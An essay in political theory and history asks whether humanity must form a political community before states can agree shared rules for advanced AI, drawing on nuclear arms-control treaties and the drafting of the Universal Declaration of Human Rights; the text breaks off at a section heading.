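# Must a global political community exist before the world can adopt shared rules for powerful technologies?

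## What the question asks

Must humanity become a single political community before states can adopt and keep common rules for powerful technologies? This is a long-standing question in political theory and international relations. Writers argued over it when the atomic bomb appeared, and versions of the argument returned with human rights, European integration and the editing of human genes. The question now concerns advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that developers intend to build.

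The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026) compares the meeting with the founding of the UN in 1945, which it attributes to a common belief that survival depended on cooperation. People who write about AI diplomacy disagree on how much unity it needs. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* asks the Dialogue to move governments toward universal solidarity and a shared purpose. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* instead recommends starting from one very basic goal that every state can accept and leaving aside the values that divide them. Deciding between them is difficult partly because "community", "rules" and "must" can each mean several things.

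### Political community and joint commitment

A political community is a group whose members see themselves as one body, accept common decisions even when a majority outvotes them, and will bear costs for one another. For example, a citizen of Denmark may think of herself as a Dane, obey a tax law that her party voted against, and help pay through that tax to rebuild a flooded town she has never visited. Other groups have only some of these traits. Shareholders accept the majority's decision without feeling that they are one people, and football supporters share an identity but aren't expected to bear costs for one another. A global political community, or "global us", would have all three traits and include all of humanity. Humanity is furthest from accepting common decisions when outvoted, since there is no world legislature whose majorities people everywhere obey.

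Inis L. Claude, a scholar of international relations, used a stricter notion of community in "Community and World Order", a 1974 essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review. His models were a family, a tiny village in the Ozarks and a college of fewer than five hundred students. Their members feel alike, share a history, expect to settle their quarrels without violence and can count on one another for help. Claude thought that neither New York nor the United Kingdom met this standard. The definition given above is looser. Members need not know or resemble each other, so a large country can qualify. If Claude's standard is the right one, almost every state already has binding rules without being a community, and the definition alone settles the question. His remark that community comes in degrees applies to the looser definition too.

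There is also a much thinner kind of "we", which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes in *Walking Together* (1990). She imagines Sue out alone when Jack starts walking beside her. Being side by side does not mean they are on a walk together, even if each hopes to go on walking beside the other and they have told each other so. They are still not walking together because, if Jack draws ahead, Sue may be sorry but has no standing to complain.

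If Jack then asks to join Sue and she says she would like the company, she becomes entitled to rebuke him for going too fast, and both of them know it. According to Gilbert, this is because each has offered to pursue the goal jointly on condition that the other does the same. The two commitments begin at the same time, and neither walker can cancel them alone. Gilbert calls the result a "plural subject" and takes it to be what "we" refers to when Sue says "we are walking to the woods".

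Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, builds the same idea around joint commitment, which several parties make together and none can cancel alone. On her account, two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means that their separate actions should add up to what a single holder of the goal would do. In one of her examples, Marta and José are walking to the bank together. José owes it to Marta to keep going, and he needs her agreement before he turns for home.

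Two further features of the example are relevant to states. First, Marta and José can be jointly committed to reaching the bank even if each secretly wants the walk to fail, and Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway while José plans to complain about his knee. Second, what they owe each other is not a moral duty, since people can jointly commit themselves to a wicked goal and still be in a position to demand that the others do their part.

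Gilbert allows for what she calls special background understandings. For example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they stroll together on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both, so Patty may stop whenever she likes. A treaty with a withdrawal clause is more like Patty's stroll than José's walk to the bank.

Applied to governments, the account means that two hostile states can be a "we" for, say, inspecting each other's laboratories, and for nothing else. This is an analogy, because the walkers are individual people, though Gilbert does hold that parties to a joint commitment need not know each other personally. The contrast between a thin "we" and a thick one is also not quite her own. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of her book of that name, explains that for Gilbert political societies also exist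 through joint commitment, in their case to uphold the society's institutions. The thin and thick "we" then differ in how much the parties have committed themselves to. Gilbert also connects acting together with a sense of solidarity and unity. If that holds between states, a narrow agreement might lead to a thicker "we" over time, but she relies on reflection about how people ordinarily talk and feel, and did not measure whether the feeling lasts.

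### Declarations, treaties and authorities over states

"Shared rules" can mean a declaration, a treaty, or the orders of an authority that can overrule states. These require very different degrees of political community.

A declaration is a text in which states proclaim principles without binding themselves in law. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no binding obligations, but some texts with that title are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong. The guide also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which states did not originally intend to be binding, but whose provisions may have reflected customary law or become part of it later. A government gives up little by joining a non-binding declaration, so it needs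 little fellow feeling to do so. Just before the Geneva meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) predicted in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that some diplomat there would declare that AI must benefit all of humanity. They observed that hardly anyone could disagree, and that the hard part was whether institutions would follow.

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is any written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. The parties must perform it in good faith. It creates no duties for other states without their consent, although a rule in the treaty can still bind them if that rule becomes customary law. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, even an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. A treaty therefore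 requires about as much of a "we" as the Horsebarn Road example does.

An authority that can overrule states could, for example, close a country's data centre over that country's objection. Arguments about political community apply most strongly to this kind of authority, because the losing government has to accept a decision it voted against and its citizens may have to make real sacrifices for people elsewhere. States would normally create such an authority by treaty, so they would consent once, at the start, to decisions it had not yet made.

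Each state has several chances to hold back as a treaty is made. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the treaty's wording. By default, the Vienna Convention requires all participating states to consent to the text, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many negotiations instead work by consensus, which lets any single state block a decision.

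Next, states sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet establish a state's consent to be bound (IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*). The signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state accepts the treaty as binding when it later ratifies it. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. When ratifying, a state may also enter a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for that state, if the treaty permits it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

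Finally, the treaty enters into force, often once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and sometimes only if they include certain kinds of state. It then binds the states that have consented to it. Reaching this stage can take years. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. According to a January 2026 article in China Daily, existing institutions are poorly suited to AI partly because treaty-making is slow and AI develops fast.

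When states adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds vote, an outvoted government can still decline to ratify it, so the vote is not majority rule among states. The consensus rule gives that government the stronger power to block the text for everyone else.

### Three meanings of "must"

The claim that a global political community must exist first may concern adoption, meaning that states without a common identity will never agree on the rule. It may concern compliance, meaning that states might agree but will cheat or leave when the rule starts to hurt their interests. Or it may concern legitimacy, meaning that without such a community the rule would lack rightful authority over the people who live under it. Someone can believe any one of these and reject the other two.

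People can adopt a rule and comply with it even if it isn't legitimate. Suppose that Jack and Sue go for a walk, that Sue gets to set the pace and choose every turning, and that Jack goes along with this all afternoon. They have adopted a rule and kept it, but on most views of fairness it isn't legitimate, because Sue likes to dawdle and never asks what Jack would prefer, and he agreed mainly because he did not want to walk alone. Gilbert raises this sort of doubt herself when she says that one can always ask whether walkers reached their decisions fairly and whose interests the arrangement ignores.

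A treaty among the few states able to build the most advanced AI could be in the same position. The parties might negotiate it easily and keep it perfectly, while most of the world's population had no part in it. *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, holds that the legitimacy of global AI governance will depend on whether it is genuinely inclusive. Inclusion requires less than community does, because people can have a say in a rule without seeing themselves as one people or agreeing to obey a world majority.

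### The rival views and how to test them

The community-first view is that common rules or institutions last only where a political community already exists. Claude called people who hold this view "Niebuhrians", after the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who argued for it against advocates of world government in the 1940s. Claude had long considered himself a Niebuhrian.

On the rules-first view, common rules and institutions can create the political community. Claude gave the example of advocates of world government, who wanted to build ambitious structures and expected the supporting community to develop afterwards. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas later defended a version of this view, applied to Europe, against the jurist Dieter Grimm.

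The accommodation view is that order requires only workable terms between separate communities, not a common one. Claude reached this view by re-examining successful states. He judged that they had learned to manage the communities inside them without merging them, and he concluded about world community that "the impossible is unnecessary". A self-enforcing treaty, designed so that each party does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating, fits this view well.

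The cases that bear on the dispute run from the atomic bomb through human rights, the European Union, the ozone treaties and human gene editing to the agreements that states have made or might make on AI. Four questions make them comparable:

- What sense of common membership did the parties have beforehand?
- What did they adopt: a declaration, a treaty, or an authority over themselves?
- Did they keep it? A commitment takes hold when it passes from adopted text to changed conduct, and many never do.
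- Did common feeling grow afterwards?

The last two questions can't yet be answered for rules that are only proposals. Another approach is to study individuals, through experiments on whether people who identify with humanity cooperate more.

The strict community-first view holds that states can never adopt and keep shared rules without a political community, so a single case in which they did is enough to refute it. Community could still be useful, because with more of it the same states might have agreed sooner or accepted a stricter rule.

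Failures need equal care, because states with no common identity may abandon a rule because it demanded too much or because nobody could check who was cheating. Common feeling that grows after a treaty may have another cause, so the rules-first view needs evidence that the treaty contributed to the growth as well as evidence that it came first. States may also keep an undemanding rule without any community, but that is weak evidence that they would keep one limiting a technology on which they think their security depends.

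## The atomic bomb, world government and the later nuclear treaties

Fifty governments signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco in June 1945, and the United States Senate approved it in late July by 89 votes to 2. Nine days later, an American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single atomic bomb. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, recalled that the peace movement had united behind the Charter as never before, and that the bomb revived its old disagreements. Some groups still saw the UN as the attainable next step. Others wanted a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes as one political authority over all humankind. The Charter had not created such an authority. Every state kept its own armed forces, and any of five great powers could veto action by the Security Council.

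### The case for world government

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer, published *The Anatomy of Peace* shortly before Hiroshima. He observed that tribes and cities fought one another while they recognised no higher law, and stopped when they came under a common one. He concluded that war results from contact between sovereign units, and that nations would keep fighting until they too had a common law above them. He thought treaties could not replace such a law because each government remained free to break them. His argument does not require the warring groups to like each other first. The wars between Florence and Siena fit his pattern, as they ended once both cities had the same ruler. The example also presents a difficulty, because Siena came under that ruler only after a long siege starved it into surrender in 1555.

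Albert Einstein recommended the book, and in the Atlantic Monthly in November 1945 he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union draft a constitution for a world government, hand over their military power to it and then invite other states to join. He thought the three did not need similar political systems because the drafters could find ways to fit them together. He admitted that a world government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

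Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, groups Einstein with Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, and the columnist Dorothy Thompson. All three wanted a world state immediately because they believed nothing else could prevent a third world war with atomic weapons. In 1948, an advocate in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* also thought such a war was inevitable unless the United States quickly led efforts to turn the UN into a limited world government.

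Hutchins also led the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, a group of scholars who published a draft in 1948. Under the draft, voters around the world would choose delegates, who would meet in nine regional groups and elect a president and a law-making council. Earth, water, air and energy would become the common property of the human race. The preamble called for the age of nations to end and the era of humanity to begin.

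In *World Law and World Reform*, the philosopher Susanne Langer (1951) added the psychological claim that institutions shape moral feeling. If she was right, people who pay into the same treasury and take their disputes to the same courts may gradually begin to feel obligations to one another, and a world government could produce the loyalty it lacked at the start.

Langer's claim is important to the rules-first view. The other writers argued mainly that humanity needed a world government to survive. Even if they were right, that need is no reason to expect that people would obey one.

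### Niebuhr's reply

Reinhold Niebuhr taught Christian ethics at Union Theological Seminary in New York. He had criticised plans for postwar world order as early as 1942, and in April 1949 he published "The Illusion of World Government", part of which appears in Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?* (2017). His argument has six premises:

1. Modern technology has made people everywhere depend on one another without making them trust one another, and it has made their wars deadlier.
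2. The fact that people need a world government does not show that they are able to create one.
3. Communities do not begin with a contract. People respected each other's rights before anyone wrote a legal code, so nations can't become a community by copying individuals who supposedly once agreed on laws.
4. Force can uphold the law only where the community as a whole obeys it anyway, so that the police need to coerce only a stubborn minority.
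5. A government can therefore do only a limited amount to unite a divided people.
6. The forces that were uniting the world in 1949 were weak, and an ideological conflict divided it into hostile camps.

Niebuhr concluded that people could not create a working world government by agreeing to have one, though he allowed that a tyrant might impose a government by force. He thought people should instead build institutions no more ambitious than the existing community could support.

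The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. In a town of ten thousand where fifty people steal, a small police force can arrest the thieves because everyone else cooperates or at least stays out of the way. In the world of 1949, the most likely offenders were the United States and the Soviet Union. To coerce either one, a world police force would have had to fight a world war, which is what the advocates of world government wanted to prevent.

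In the full essay, Niebuhr considered what might hold the world together, including trade, fear of mutual destruction and a sense of duty towards people abroad. He thought fear of mutual destruction was weaker than fear of a particular enemy. Peoples had often united against a common foe, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they feared each other. The political theorist Daniel Deudney has since disputed this. According to Craig, Deudney holds that smaller political units merged in the past when new military technology made fighting between them suicidal, and that states could unite for the same reason.

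Niebuhr also responded to the advocates' favourite precedent, the American constitution of 1787. The thirteen states had already fought a war together, and one stated purpose of their constitution was to make an existing union more perfect. Most of their leaders also shared a language and a legal tradition. Even so, civil war broke out in 1861.

His fifth premise is easier to dispute. The historian Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) describes how many rural people in nineteenth-century France spoke little French and felt few ties to the nation until schools, roads and military service drew them into it. The French state was centuries old by then, so a government can do a lot to create a community. But French kings had assembled much of that state by war and inheritance, and it could enforce its laws while loyalty grew. A world government founded by consent would need that loyalty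 much sooner.

Niebuhr argued against an authority over states. He defended the UN, whose modest powers he thought were about right for the community that existed. A treaty that two hostile states sign and keep would therefore refute the strict view that a community must come first, but not Niebuhr's position.

### Morgenthau and the world state

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born political scientist at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He argued that peace inside a country depends on the government's overwhelming force, on loyalties that cut across internal quarrels, and on people's expectation of at least some justice. He thought a world state might have the force, but that only a society could produce the loyalties and the expectation. He doubted that Americans would obey a world government that opened their borders to large numbers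 of Russian, Chinese and Indian immigrants each year, and concluded that a world community had to come before a world state.

Morgenthau and Niebuhr belonged to the realists, who explain international politics largely by the pursuit of power. Most realists today consider a world state utopian, but according to Scheuerman (2010), in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, the mid-century realists regarded one as a desirable long-term goal, provided that reformers also built the "supranational society" it would need. Morgenthau hoped to build this society using an idea from David Mitrany, according to Scheuerman's *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*. Mitrany wanted states to begin with practical tasks that they could handle best together. Governments that jointly ran a river or a postal service would get used to cooperating and could then take on larger tasks.

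This makes Morgenthau's position less purely community-first than it looks. He thought a community had to exist before a world state could, but he expected modest shared institutions to help create that community. He also judged that governments had scrupulously observed international law in most cases during its four hundred years, without a world state. He was more cautious about moral declarations. Scheuerman reports that Morgenthau thought the same moral idea could mean different things to an American, a Russian and an Indian, so agreement on the words could hide a serious political dispute.

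Thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles then put all of humanity at risk. Craig finds that Niebuhr and Morgenthau both concluded around 1960 that these weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but could not explain how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. Morgenthau did endorse a more limited step in 1960, an international agency with far-reaching power over nuclear energy and the production of nuclear weapons.

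Neither man had given up the earlier argument, but they now believed that survival required something that was impossible without a world community. Morgenthau's gradual method made the problem worse, because a supranational society might take generations to form and a nuclear war could happen at any time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had once accepted the harsh alternative, arguing that war on the Soviet Union was the only way to get world government because the Soviet Union would not consent to it.

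### Claude's third position

Inis Claude offered a way out of this predicament in a 1974 essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review. He noticed that the two camps disagreed about whether institutions or community should come first, but both believed that a working world order would eventually need a community. Both had taken this belief from the national state, which they assumed to be a large community.

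Claude doubted first that a world community could form. He thought modern life was more clearly dissolving small communities than creating large ones, although the usual argument is that trade, travel and education have steadily enlarged human communities and will go on doing so. The farming neighbourhood where his mother grew up had vanished, its people scattered from Maine to California. He thought modernisation had done more than any government in London to erode a separate Welsh identity. People who lose their old ties do not automatically acquire ties to humanity.

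Claude then asked how successful states work. He defined them as just and stable societies that satisfy their members well enough to keep order mainly by persuasion. He called their way of handling internal differences "managed pluralism". It requires communities willing to adjust to one another and leaders skilled at bringing about the adjustment. For the world, he recommended order among communities instead of a single community. He admitted that this left governments with the familiar problems of dealing with foreign states.

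Claude's argument depends heavily on his strict definition of community. Canada has English and French speakers who disagree about a great deal, and he would presumably have called it a managed society. On the looser definition it is still a political community, since most Canadians see themselves as citizens of one country and accept being outvoted. Claude shows that people can live under a common government without being alike or feeling close, but not that they can do so without being willing to be outvoted, and he wanted "citizenship" in place of "brotherhood".

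A state also has a government that can manage disputes by taxing a rich region to help a poor one, or by sending police when persuasion fails. The world has no such government, so states have to manage their disputes by bargaining. The accommodation view is most convincing for treaties that rivals have a self-interested reason to keep. The political theorist David Held wanted more than such treaties. Scheuerman reports that Held thought a global democracy could work without wide agreement on beliefs and values, provided that citizens shared a commitment to democracy. Classical realists would have replied that such a democracy also needs a developed society to hold it together.

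### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control the bomb called for an authority above states. In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote most of the committee's report. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was the board's leading physicist.

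The consultants began with a technical problem. A plant that makes fuel for a nuclear power station can also make material for a bomb. If each country ran its own plants and only promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to look for small diversions of material within large, legitimate industries. Rival governments would also have strong reason to prepare in case the promises were broken.

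They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, an idea that some plans for AI have since borrowed. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. National bodies could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because a government that opened a uranium mine would break the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, who would still have plants of their own.

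President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed international atomic authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. All states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans rejected this because they would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet government rejected Baruch's plan because it would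 have had to open its territory to foreign managers and halt its project while the United States still had bombs.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Craig claims that those who drafted the Baruch Plan quietly intended it to fail, so that both countries could continue their atomic projects. This strong claim fits Lilienthal's consultants badly, because they had worked hard to design a plan the Soviet Union might accept and disliked Baruch's changes.

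I think that conflicting interests explain most of this failure.

Whichever side gave up its weapons or its secrecy first would have been vulnerable if the other cheated, and no one had found a sequence of steps that protected both. Goodwill did not remove this kind of problem even between close allies. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic weapons information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and the British government decided a few months later to make its own.

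The lack of a political community helps explain the dispute over the veto. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet government would have had to accept punishment by a majority it expected to be hostile. Accepting majority decisions is a defining trait of a political community. Greater trust might also have made the order of the steps matter less. The failure is therefore good evidence that rivals will not readily create an authority over themselves, but much weaker evidence about ordinary treaties.

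### The test ban of 1963

Seventeen years later the same rivals agreed on a much narrower measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests, as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

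Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to check for small underground ones, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government offered at most three. An atmospheric test leaves debris that other countries can detect from outside, so a ban limited to such tests needed no inspectors.

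Each party had its own reasons to comply. Fallout had contaminated milk, and researchers had found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Both superpowers already had plenty of weapons and could keep developing new ones by testing underground, and they carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The three original parties have never returned to testing in the atmosphere, which makes the treaty close to self-enforcing. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China, which had not yet tested one, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

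This case refutes the strict community-first view. Two governments that were preparing to destroy each other adopted a binding rule about their most important weapons and followed it for decades. However, the rule required them to give up little, and the countries that would have had to give up more did not join.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member commits to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

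The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether the non-nuclear states keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

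Every UN member except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan has joined the NPT, although North Korea says that it has left. The main refusals and breaches are these:

- **India** never joined, and objected to a treaty that let five states keep what it denied to others. It exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998.
- **Pakistan** never joined either, and tested weapons a few weeks after India's tests of 1998.
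- **Israel** has stayed outside and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Most outside experts believe that it has had them since the 1960s.
- **North Korea** joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

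This restraint is only partly due to the NPT. Many members never had the money or the wish to build a bomb. Germany and Japan rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their early programmes. A non-nuclear state also gains if its neighbours make the same promise and inspectors can check that they keep it. None of these reasons requires people to see themselves as members of one humanity.

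Argentina and Brazil give better evidence that rules and trust can support each other. Both had secret enrichment programmes under military rule, and both rejected the NPT as discriminatory. In the late 1980s, after elected governments took over, the two presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the countries set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Both joined the NPT later in the decade. Some trust clearly came before the agency, and regular inspection probably strengthened it, but democracy and growing trade also brought the countries closer.

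The division into two classes has given the NPT a legitimacy problem. Non-nuclear members complain that the five recognised powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century after promising to negotiate on disarmament. Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada opposed the draft because of its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked a draft that referred to the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied. Members scheduled the next review for New York in April and May 2026. A failed review does not release anyone from the treaty, so its basic promises can survive even when members can no longer agree on a final document.

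### Limits between the United States and the Soviet Union

The two largest nuclear powers also began limiting their own arsenals in 1972. The table lists the main agreements, the last of which Russia signed as the successor to the Soviet Union.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Ran for five years |
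| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | Numbers of long-range missile launchers and bombers | Satellites | Never entered into force; both sides largely observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach |
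| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | On-site inspections and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads for each side | Up to 18 inspections a year for each side, and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty shows why enemies might want such limits. If one side builds missile defences, the other can respond by building more missiles, and both then pay for a race that leaves neither safer. Limiting defences removes one reason for the race. Each side could count the other's launch sites by satellite, and the 1972 agreements forbade interference with those satellites. If one party had cheated on a large scale, the other would probably have noticed in time to respond. This is accommodation much as Claude described it, although no leader above the two governments managed it.

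Better political relations seem to have allowed deeper cuts. The agreements of the 1970s left the American and Soviet arsenals free to grow in important respects, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 before falling to roughly 12,000 today. Much of the fall came as the Cold War ended. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or agreed inspections. The two countries were still far from forming one political community, but they could take larger risks once they feared each other less.

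The treaties did not create a lasting bond. Relations improved after 1972 but worsened badly when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. For more than fifty years before that, the two powers had nearly always had some agreed limit on their long-range weapons.

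### The prohibition treaty of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons invokes humanity more openly than any of these agreements. It grew out of conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria at which governments, doctors and survivors of the atomic bombings discussed what nuclear weapons do to people. Its preamble states that the risks of these weapons concern the security of all humanity. Members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use them, and the rule is the same for every state.

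In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than seventy states had joined it by the end of 2025. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has Japan, which suffered the atomic bombings but relies on American nuclear protection.

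The members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have kept their promise, but nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the new treaty required little change in their conduct. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons shameful to own, as earlier bans did for chemical and biological weapons, and that could still happen. So far, the appeal to a common humanity has persuaded many governments to join, but none that would have had to disarm.

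## The adoption of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of rights in thirty articles, in Paris on 10 December 1948. It covers civil and political rights, such as a fair trial and free speech, and economic and social rights, such as education and a decent standard of living. The governments that negotiated it included those that had failed to agree on the atomic bomb, and during the last months of debate the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. Although the governments did not form a political community and disagreed about where rights come from, none voted against the text.

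### The drafting, 1946 to 1948

The UN Charter commits members to promoting human rights but does not define them. Columbia University's *Drafting History* explains that the Charter required a commission on human rights but left open whether anyone should write a bill of rights. President Truman predicted in San Francisco that one would follow. The UN set up the Commission on Human Rights in 1946 and made drafting the bill its first task. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission, which had eighteen member governments.

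Her vice-chairman was Peng-chun Chang of China, a playwright and educator who had studied in New York. Charles Malik of Lebanon, a Christian philosopher, was the rapporteur. The three officers were supposed to begin the draft themselves. According to openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*, they reportedly spent much of their first meeting on philosophy, with Malik defending natural rights and Chang arguing for a Confucian approach. Roth, in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, considers their disagreements fruitful, but they did not produce a draft. The drafting went to John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who directed the UN's human rights division.

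Humphrey based his draft of 48 articles on the constitutions of many countries and on earlier proposals for an international bill of rights, so many of the rights he listed were already law somewhere. He also suggested a preamble describing each person as a citizen both of a state and of the world, and his first article gave everyone a duty of loyalty to their state and to the United Nations. Later drafters dropped both ideas, and nothing in the final text comes as close to proclaiming a global political community.

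René Cassin, a French jurist, revised the draft in June 1947. He wrote a new preamble and opening articles and put the rest in a clearer order. One United Nations page credits him with the first draft, while another says Humphrey was assigned to prepare the preliminary one. Most of Cassin's articles reworked Humphrey's.

A drafting committee of eight states discussed Cassin's version, and the full Commission revised it in Geneva in December 1947 and again the following spring. In the autumn of 1948 the draft went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social questions and includes every UN member. Malik chaired the committee through 81 meetings and 168 proposed amendments.

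Early in 1947, Hansa Mehta, a member of the Commission, proposed that the Security Council investigate human rights violations and enforce redress. Australia proposed an international court of human rights. Either plan would have created an authority over states, and the declaration included neither.

### Article 1 from draft to final text

Humphrey's draft had no equivalent of the present Article 1. In Cassin's version, all men were free members of one family, had equal dignity and rights, and were to regard each other as brothers. Malik wanted to add that people are endowed with reason. Chang thought reason alone was too narrow and suggested the Confucian idea of *ren*, which he explained as "two-man-mindedness", or an awareness of other people. The committee translated this as "conscience". It is a poor translation, since a person's conscience can be entirely private, but the word was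 familiar to Christians and secular readers.

By the end of 1947 the draft described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. It still began with "all men", and Mehta warned that some readers would take this to exclude women. Columbia University's *Article 1* credits the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, led by Bodil Begtrup of Denmark, with the change to "human beings". Roosevelt doubted that the change was necessary because she thought people already understood "mankind" to include women. The drafters also settled on "a spirit of brotherhood" and decided that they did not need to mention sisters.

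In the Third Committee, Brazil proposed adding that human beings are created in the image of God. Chang replied that China had a large share of the world's population and its own ideals, which he had not asked the committee to write into the text. Brazil withdrew its amendment. Belgium then proposed deleting "by nature". Many delegates read these words as a harmless remark about human nature, but others feared a theological argument about the source of rights. The committee deleted them by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions.

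Chang next wanted to remove the clause about reason and conscience. Malik objected that the article ought to state what distinguishes people from animals. According to Columbia University, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, pointed out that the clause could stay if it did not name the source of these qualities. The final text says that human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience" without naming a source. A Catholic can take the source to be God, a Confucian can think of moral cultivation, and an atheist need not assume any source.

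The word "brotherhood" also turned out to imply very little. On the last evening of debate, the Syrian delegate, Abdul Rahman Kayaly, recalled asking the Third Committee what it meant and finding that everyone took it to mean the individual's right to live, to be free and to be secure. On his account, the article required less than brothers usually expect of each other, and did not require the people of one country to bear burdens for those of another.

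### Other ways of avoiding a dispute

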